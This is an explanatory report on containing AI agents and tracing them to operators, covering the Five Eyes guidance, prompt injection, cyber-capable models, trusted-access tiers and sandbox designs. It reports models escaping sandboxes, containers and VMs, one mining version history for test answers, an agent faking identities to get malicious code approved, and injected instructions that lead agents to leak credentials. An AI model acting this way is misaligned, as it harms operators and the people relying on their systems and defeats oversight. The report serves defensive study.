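# Containing AI agents in sensitive systems and tracing them to their operators

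## AI agents, their operators and the systems they work in

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes by predicting how a text will continue, one piece at a time. Used alone, such a model can draft an email or suggest a command, and a person decides whether to send or run it. An agent can send the email or run the command itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, made the same distinction between systems that mainly generate information for people to review and agents that use tools, enter company systems and act with limited human intervention (ASD, 2026).

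An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its task, tools and access. A bank, water utility or security team that gives an agent access to its systems has to settle what the agent can reach and who answers for it. Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. Traceability is the ability to link an action to the agent that took it and to the responsible operator. An operator can manage one and neglect the other. For example, an agent confined to a single folder is well contained, but its actions are hard to trace if it runs under a login that ten people share. Giving an agent its own named credential makes it easy to trace, but it is barely contained if it also has rights over the whole network.

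### From a task to a changed record

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle purchasing. A supplier emails an invoice, and the agent has to match it with the contract and approve the payment.

The operator's staff first pick a model, write standing instructions and connect the agent to tools, in this case the mailbox, the contract archive and the payment system. They also decide what the agent may do with each tool. Under the rule of least privilege, each party gets only the access its task requires, so this agent would be able to read contracts but not edit them, and to approve payments only up to a set sum. These permissions largely determine the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has.

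The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It combines the standing instructions, the task and the text of the invoice into one input, sends that to the model, and carries out the model's tool calls. Much of an agent's ability comes from this layer. In an update on harnesses, ASD (2026) attributed capability to the engineered system rather than to the model alone, and judged that a capable harness running mid-tier models can achieve security results comparable to those of top-tier models.

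The input usually goes to a vendor, the company that hosts the model and keeps an account for each customer who calls it, so the vendor can match the call to a customer. Some operators instead use an open-weight model, whose parameters they can download and run on their own machines. No outside company then has an account record of the call.

The model's reply is only text, in this case the name of the payment tool, the invoice number and the amount, in a format that the harness recognises as a tool call. No money has moved yet. *What is an AI agent harness?*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a cycle in which the agent selects a tool, the harness executes the call, and the result goes back to the model as new context.

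Several controls apply between a call's proposal and its execution. The harness can check the call against a list of permitted actions or hold it until a person approves it. If the call involves code, the harness can run it in a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the rest of a machine or network. Requests to other computers are subject to egress control, the rules on which outside destinations a system may send data to.

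The payment system receives a request with a token, a digital credential that proves who is calling a service and what the caller may do. It does not receive the operator's instructions or the model's output. The token refers to a principal, which is any party, human or software, that a system can identify and grant rights to. If that principal may approve payments of this size, the system records the approval and makes the payment. The agent gets its right to pay through delegation, in which a person or another agent passes it limited authority. The operator can limit this authority by issuing a token that covers few actions and expires soon.

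The harness adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop continues until the task ends. The harness, the vendor and the payment system can each log their part. Monitoring software can compare those logs with the agent's usual behaviour, and staff who see something wrong can halt the loop or cancel the token. If the money went to the wrong account and nobody knows whose agent sent the request, investigators turn to attribution, which means identifying the operator behind an observed action, usually after the event.

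Very little of what contains AI agents and traces them to their operators is inside the model. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a summary of discussions among financial firms about AI in cyber defence, suggests that guardrails in the model may be only one part of the design, alongside controls in the harness, the user permissions and the operating environment.

### The Five Eyes guidance

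*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sets out the risks of such systems. ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six government agencies represent all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May 2026.

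The agencies begin by stating that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. They give no figures and name no deployments, so readers have to rely on the agencies' authority as advisers to those sectors. The statement also fits poorly with their own advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still included the statement after the page changed in September.

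The guidance divides the risks into five classes, each with an invented scenario.

| Risk class | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent holds more access than its task requires, or someone steals or imitates its identity | An attacker takes over a purchasing agent's rights and approves payments |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure: unvetted outside components, permission checks only at start-up, weak separation between agents | Through a compromised scheduling component, an attacker exploits a customer-support agent's stored permissions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
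| Behaviour | An agent acts in an unexpected or harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both |
| Structural | Faults spread through connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth until resources run short, accept one another's false outputs and pick a malicious tool |
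| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents together get a payment or a record wrong, and fragmented logs obscure which of them caused the error |

The accountability class comes closest to addressing who is responsible for an agent. As part of their response, the agencies say developers should build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. This is not yet settled practice. In *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, leave open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit that user's permissions. They expect some blend of the two.

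A key pair identifies an agent to other software, but an organisation still needs people who are accountable for the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK agency's shorter companion advice is that a team should work out before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

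### The confused deputy

The purchasing scenario in the guidance is an example of the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its rights on their behalf. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), drew the idea from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated customers' code into runnable form, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

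The compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and could not declare which it was using for a given file. Hardy identified this as the error, and no single line of code was at fault. He proposed capabilities as the remedy. A capability is one object that both designates a file and grants the right to write to it. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination file, and could give only a capability they already held.

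The guidance gives a similar example with an AI agent in place of the compiler. A company gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had thought dangerous, and uses it to exploit all of the agent's permissions. With carefully worded requests, the attacker alters contracts and gets payments through that an ordinary user could not change or approve. The attack takes longer to discover because the logs show what looks like a trusted agent's usual work.

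Hardy could redesign his system so that the compiler no longer mixed up its two authorities. That fix is hard to apply to language models because of prompt injection, in which content an agent reads contains hidden instructions that it may follow as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening tool. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply.

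Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with properly built queries, because the database then handles commands and data separately. A language model, however, receives its instructions, the invoice and the hidden sentence all as text to continue. Researchers have tried methods such as marking untrusted passages or training models to give priority to genuine instructions, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The Australian agency has reached a similar conclusion, according to the iTnews headline *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

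An operator can estimate its exposure simply. If strangers can put text in front of the model, the worst case is roughly what they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent would then have no more power over the payment system while reading a supplier's email than the supplier has. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a business cannot accept the remaining risk.

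### Three sources of harm

Anthropic distinguishes three sources of trouble, one of which is outside attackers. These attackers may use prompt injection or attack the harness and its supporting software by conventional means.

Users can also cause harm, through malice or carelessness. A user may run a destructive command without understanding it, or ask the agent to bypass a check because it is annoying. The scenario of the insider and the firewall logs is another example, although the six agencies classify it under behaviour. The agent followed its instructions, and the problem was that its permissions allowed the deletion even at the request of someone outside the privileged IT group.

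The model can also misbehave when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic has seen real cases in its own models. Claude once escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and on another occasion it searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models misread situations less often, but they are also better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid.

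A payment request can look the same to the payment system whether it results from a dishonest employee, an odd inference by the model or a hidden sentence in an invoice. In each case, the request is well-formed and arrives with a valid token.

### Changing what is likely and limiting what is possible

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and ignore injected instructions, and they can add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. These measures make harmful actions less likely but don't rule them out. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When the attacker could adapt and try 100 times, the success rate was around 5 to 6%.

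If *p* is the chance of a harmful action and *D* is the damage it does, the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Training lowers *p*, while limits on the environment, such as a sandbox, an egress rule or a narrow token, cap *D*. The cap stays the same however many attempts are made, and whichever of the three sources is behind them. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can leak it. This is why Anthropic advises building containment into the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second, and why David C asks designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time.

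A limit on what an agent can access is only as sound as the software that enforces it, and it does not prevent harm within the permitted area. An agent allowed to edit a folder can ruin every file in it. The limit also makes an agent less useful, since an agent with no access to the payment system cannot pay invoices. But a firm limit can allow an agent more freedom within it. Anthropic offers programmers a ready-made container for its coding agent so that the agent can run without a person approving each step. It also notes that an operator can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to live systems.

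## Why defenders who use advanced models need more containment

Unlike most operators, security teams want an agent to find flaws in software, write code that proves a flaw is real, and search live systems for signs of an intruder. An agent that can do this has many of the skills, and often much of the access, that an attacker would want. Teams may have to run it with weaker safeguards in the model, and much of what it reads comes from attackers. Each organisation that adopts such an agent also adds another place where containment can fail. These are the main reasons to think that defenders need more containment than other operators, though the evidence for some of these reasons is stronger than for others.

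### Skills that serve both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix, and attackers look for the same ones. Defenders often write exploits too, to find out how serious a flaw is or to check that a patch has fixed it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software and withheld it from general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Anthropic attributes this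 to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that developers can't easily make a model good at coding without also making it good at hacking.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes tests of Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Mythos Preview solved expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time and was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It struggled against a hardened environment with active defenders.

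Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous abilities. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI responded by tightening its own containment with stricter isolation and more monitoring.

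How much access a defender's agent needs depends on the task. A team that wants an agent to search source code for flaws can give it a copy of the code on an isolated machine, but incident response, the work of investigating and ending an intrusion, requires real logs and sometimes rights on live systems. Demand for access tends to grow as models improve. Anthropic's engineers recall that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine at the company.

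### Weaker safeguards for approved defenders

Safeguards that stop attackers also stop defenders, since both may ask for the same exploit. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now run trusted-access schemes, in which they verify customers' identities and relax some safeguards for approved security work.

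OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models responded to a set of advanced requests, such as ones for bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. OpenAI both screens requests and trains its models to refuse some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and only 2.0% with the screening removed, because the model still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. This is OpenAI's own test, and it counts responses rather than successful attacks, but the gap is wide enough to show that the specialised model has lost most of the protection that trained refusals provide.

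OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its operator did not intend. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their terms since August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's current help pages describe two, under the name Daybreak. The higher tiers cover penetration testing, in which a team with the owner's permission attacks a system to find its weak points.

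| Tier | Work covered | Who can join | Main security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login; new access keys at least every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
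| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Penetration testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users | The Red Team conditions, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, secure code review | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
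| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

Most of these conditions concern people and their accounts. Background checks and hardware keys make it less likely that a criminal gets in or that someone steals a login, but they don't address a model that misbehaves unprompted or follows an instruction hidden in a file. Outbound network controls, a form of egress control, help in those cases too. Anthropic requires these controls only from Red Team Access upwards, so a team can use Defense Access to investigate malware without them. Where Anthropic does require them, it accepts the organisation's own attestation that they are in place.

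OpenAI leaves much of the containment to its customers as well. As best practice, it advises them to run security work in a sandbox, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. It also encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex, its coding agent, to switch from full-access mode to one that reviews risky actions before they run.

Models with reduced cyber refusals are a cause for concern. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that OpenAI was testing them with reduced cyber refusals at the time. Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests* describes experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute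 recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code.

The institute had deliberately made those runs permissive, with internet access on and the providers' cyber classifiers off, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. The figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would do such things in ordinary use. They also can't establish that weaker safeguards caused the behaviour without a comparison with similar runs under full safeguards. But the test conditions were closer to an approved defender's than to an ordinary customer's.

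The companies are also trying to reduce the risk without shutting defenders out. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models, including Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for customers in the Blue tier. In November it introduced another specialised model, which it trained to stay within the scope researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident.

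Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an alternative to loosening safeguards for more users. The company considers direct access the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model. In its Claude Security product, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background, and the customer receives findings and suggested patches. The customer can't prompt the model to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. These limits remove most of the customer's opportunity for misuse. The model still reads code that strangers may have written, so whoever runs the scan needs to contain the model.

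### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Some defenders avoid the provider's safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company did this after the July break-in, when its security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

The team first sent the log, which was full of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading models through commercial services. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours instead of the days the company would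 usually have expected.

The 17,000 figure is the size of the log. Hugging Face does not say how many refusals there were or name the providers. OpenAI already had a scheme that might have helped. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, listed malware analysis among the tasks on which approved defenders would meet fewer refusals. But a team needs that approval before an incident. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and the intruder at Hugging Face moved through several internal clusters over one weekend.

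Running the model locally improved containment in one respect, by keeping the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside Hugging Face's environment. Using a hosted model would have sent all of it to another company. But a local model has no vendor to watch for misuse or suspend the account, so the operator has to supply every control itself.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a capable model before they need one, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Another reason to keep a local model ready is that defenders can lose access to a hosted one through no fault of their own. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on the use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by pausing both models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes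 Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

### Reading what attackers wrote

An agent that investigates attacks reads hostile material all the time, including phishing emails, malware and logs of an intruder's commands, while an agent that handles invoices only occasionally receives a hostile one. The intruder chooses much of the text the investigating agent reads and may expect a defender's AI to read it. ASD and its Five Eyes partners give the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

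Anthropic encountered a version of this problem in its own security work. In an internal exercise, a researcher wrote a malicious prompt that got Claude to send out credentials. Someone posted the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and another employee pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether any agent picked up the prompt. The agents were at risk only because employees had shared the prompt as a normal part of investigating an attack.

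An injected instruction may also leave little trace. Anthropic notes that after one leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect the results of tool calls before they reach the model, though it concedes that this adds delay and misses some attacks.

Hugging Face found decoys in its attacker's log but did not report any instructions aimed at its agents. The case shows how much hostile text a defender's agent may have to read, although reading it caused no harm this time. The harm a hidden instruction could cause also depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that analyzes malware on a sealed machine, with no credentials, can do little damage if the malware contains such an instruction. The danger is much greater if the same agent can also change firewall rules or delete accounts.

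David C's rule of thumb is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An intruder should have no privileges, so an agent reading log text that an intruder wrote should have none on live systems. A team can follow the rule by having the agent report its findings and a person make any changes, but this gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

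### More places to contain

Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They came from industries such as power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic said existing members would move to the Specialized Access tier.

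OpenAI's scheme is larger. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) set out its expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Daybreak* now offers defenders $1 billion in credits. Axios reports that security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can also build the models into their own products. A single approval may therefore result in a model serving many customers. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

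When a new member joins one of these schemes, the model usually stays on servers run by the vendor or a cloud company instead of being copied to the member. The member adds another set of accounts, permissions, network rules and supporting software, and it can set up any of these incorrectly. A vendor can test its model once for everyone, but each operator has to set up its own environment correctly.

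### The arithmetic of expected loss

Anthropic's engineers report that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the probability of a failure, *p*, while the possible damage, *D*, has grown with the models' abilities and access. The expected loss, *p* × *D*, can therefore rise even as failures become less likely.

Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each month of a serious failure that would cost $100,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 a month. The company then moves to a better model, with only a 0.2% monthly chance of failure. Because the company trusts this model more, it also gives the model access to live systems, where a failure would cost $2 million. The expected loss rises to $4,000 a month, even though failures are less likely.

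| | Probability per month | Damage | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, little access | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Newer agent, wide access | 0.2% | $2,000,000 | $4,000 |

The agent fails a fifth as often, but each failure costs 20 times as much, so the expected loss is four times as high. But if the damage per failure had risen only to $400,000, the expected loss would have fallen to $800. The argument for more containment is strongest where an agent's access grows faster than its reliability.

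The company could get back to $1,000 a month by finding a model that fails only 0.05% of the time or by limiting the damage from a failure to $500,000. It has more control over the damage, which it can limit through its own permissions and network rules. It would also struggle to confirm the lower failure rate, since at 0.05% it would expect one failure in about 167 years of monthly use. Testing the model in advance may not confirm the rate either, because ASD and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

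Now suppose that 150 organisations each run such an agent, with the same 0.2% chance of failure, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all of them get through a month safely is 0.998 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 74%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^150 ≈ 26%

Over a year, the chance of at least one failure across the programme rises to about 97%. Whoever runs the programme should expect three or four failures a year, even though each organisation could reasonably regard its own agent as safe.

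Real failures would not be fully independent, because many sites use the same model and similar software. In the extreme case, one shared flaw would make all 150 agents fail together. The chance of any failure in a given month would then be only 0.2%, but the damage would be $300 million. The expected loss across the group is $600,000 a month whether the agents fail independently or together. Limits at each site reduce that loss in both cases, unless the sites all rely on the same faulty control.

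### The case for quicker and wider access

Restricting defenders does not stop attackers from using AI. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that China-linked groups used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, before either company had introduced its current tiers. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards against misuse. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

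Early access also gets flaws fixed. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google. OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, which have since been patched. Attackers can no longer use these flaws against anyone who has installed the updates.

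Slow approval also leaves applicants' systems exposed while they wait for models that could speed up their work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says that reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish tasks that earlier models had failed to complete in weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson is a customer whom OpenAI chose to quote, but Hugging Face, which had no product to promote, also reported saving a lot of time.

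These are good reasons to give defenders capable models quickly, but much weaker reasons to go without containment, because an attacker's use of AI does not reduce the damage a defender's own agent could do. In the invented example, the company takes on $3,000 a month of extra expected loss, which is worth it if the newer agent prevents more than that in losses from attacks. If the agent could prevent just as much with its possible damage limited to $500,000, the company would get the benefit without the extra risk.

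Containment causes problems mainly when a limit interferes with the work. Cutting off internet access does little to hinder an agent that searches a copy of source code, but a team responding to an intrusion at night may lose valuable time if the agent has to wait for approval before it can disable a stolen account.

Defenders who find flaws early also have to protect their records of those flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Until that work is done, a defender may hold a long list of serious unpatched flaws, perhaps with working exploits. An attacker who gained control of the agent, or of the folder where it stores its results, would get that list without having to find the flaws.

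### Low-risk tasks only

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. ASD and its partners point out that security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and controls designed for people do not always work on autonomous software.

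Many defenders use advanced models for high-risk work. Anthropic estimates that for most of the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Its Specialized Access tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure. Anthropic reviews every application to that tier with the US government. Two US agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, helped write the advice to use agents for low-risk tasks.

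The difference may depend partly on what counts as risk. Scanning a copy of a bank's source code in a sandbox involves sensitive material but can't interrupt any payments. It violates the agencies' advice as written but keeps most of the protection they intended. An authorised attack on a live power grid is not low-risk by any definition. The advice is a good starting point for an ordinary organisation with little experience of agents, but it is less useful to a team whose work is all sensitive, because it doesn't specify how much containment would make an exception acceptable.

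### Agents as insiders

The same guidance also compares a compromised agent to an insider threat, the term security teams use for harm by someone with legitimate access. An attacker who controls the agent can use its access to steal data or switch off defences while the agent appears to work normally. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also said that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

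The comparison is useful because nobody has to decide whether a model is trustworthy. A bank limits what each employee can approve and requires two people for a large transfer, without assuming that its staff are thieves. It can apply the same rules to an agent. The comparison suits security teams especially well because they have some of the widest access in an organisation, and the agents they deploy often inherit it.

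The comparison with employees has limits, though. The threat of dismissal or prosecution deters many employees but can't be relied on to deter an agent. Agents' failures are also less independent than employees', because a hundred agents built on one model may all fall for the same trick. And an agent can take thousands of actions before a manager looks at the first alert, so a monthly review of access logs, which might catch an embezzler, would come far too late.

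## Isolating the agent's code: containers, system sandboxes and virtual machines

An agent's code runs on a computer that the operator wants to protect, called the host, and the operator can choose how much of the host the code can reach. The host's kernel, the core of its operating system, controls its memory, files and network connections. To open a file, for example, a program must make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel they leave exposed to the agent's code.

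### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs code directly on the host, but the kernel enforces extra limits on it. macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. On Linux, seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the files. An operator might let the code read and write in a project folder but block writes elsewhere and all network connections. Anthropic says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, any program started by a sandboxed command inherits the same limits, so the agent can't escape them by launching a second program.

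The sandboxed code and the host share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could give the code control of the whole machine, including the user's files and passwords. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, present a process sandbox for Linux that is not designed to protect against kernel flaws. When hostile code from several customers runs on the same hardware, they recommend a small virtual machine.

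A process sandbox also restricts only the programs run inside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that the sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands (the text instructions an agent gives the operating system). The agent's file-editing tools and its connections to other software run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers this sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and offers a separate package that encloses all of Claude Code.

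### Containers

A container gives code its own view of the machine. Linux features called namespaces give it a separate file system, network and list of running programs, while other features cap its memory and processor time. Docker is the best-known container software. Containers still send their system calls to the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a bug in that kernel therefore affects all of them. An attacker who exploited such a bug could reach the host and every other container on it.

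Containers are not always safer than process sandboxes, because their strength depends on how they are set up. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the company's process sandbox "good" because of its secure defaults, but calls the strength of containers "setup dependent". Its example of a hardened container has no administrator rights and no network connection, can't alter its own system files, and can use at most 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. Without these settings, a container gives much less protection. In tests for *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes. They also had some success against harder targets in the container software and the kernel.

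### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself. Malicious code would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

gVisor still relies on the host's operating system, so its protection is incomplete. For that reason, *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks its isolation below that of full virtualisation. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it supports fewer programs than Docker.

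### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among VMs and imitates the devices, such as disks and network cards, that each operating system expects. Code that takes over a VM's kernel controls that VM but not the host. The VM and the host still share the hardware, the hypervisor and the software that imitates devices, so a flaw in any of these could expose the host and its other VMs.

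A microVM is a VM with most of this shared software removed. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud business built, keeps network and storage devices but drops USB and graphics support, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026).

Removing unused devices has become more important because some models can now attack the hypervisor's software. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary Linux VM. The model escaped three times, the last time after the tester rebuilt the VM software from its newest source code. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM gives an attacker too many parts to exploit, and that even running it with a display adds more. The tester used a general-purpose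 VM, so a microVM might have been harder to escape.

### What isolation costs

The start-up times and the database results in this table come from Wang and Zheng, and the other figures from Anthropic.

| Form | Start-up time | Cost once running |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | About 6 ms (Sandlock) or 30 ms (bubblewrap) | No measurable slowdown for Sandlock in a database test |
| Docker container | About 300 ms | About 24% fewer requests per second in the same test |
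| gVisor | About 200 ms | None for pure computation; simple system calls take twice as long; constant opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Firecracker microVM | About 100 ms | Under 5 MiB of extra memory; Anthropic rates the overhead of VMs in general as high |

Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. The pair ran their benchmarks on a single workstation and tested only Sandlock and Docker, so the other start-up times are rough guides. Still, a microVM can apparently start faster than a Docker container, so stronger isolation doesn't necessarily mean slower start-up.

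Startup time matters most if every command gets a fresh sandbox. An agent that runs 40 commands a minute would spend 12 seconds of each minute starting Docker containers, but only a quarter of a second starting Sandlock. If the operator keeps one container open for the whole session, the agent waits only once.

The slowdown from gVisor also depends on the workload. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to reply. Reading long files took 20 to 40% longer, but this hardly affected how quickly the agents responded.

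Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. Respondents reported obstacles including difficult installation and awkward file sharing. Prasakis recruited them informally, partly through a professional network and a university course, so the percentage may not hold for programmers in general.

### Anthropic's three designs

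In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates the agents in three of its products. It advises matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge what the agent is about to do.

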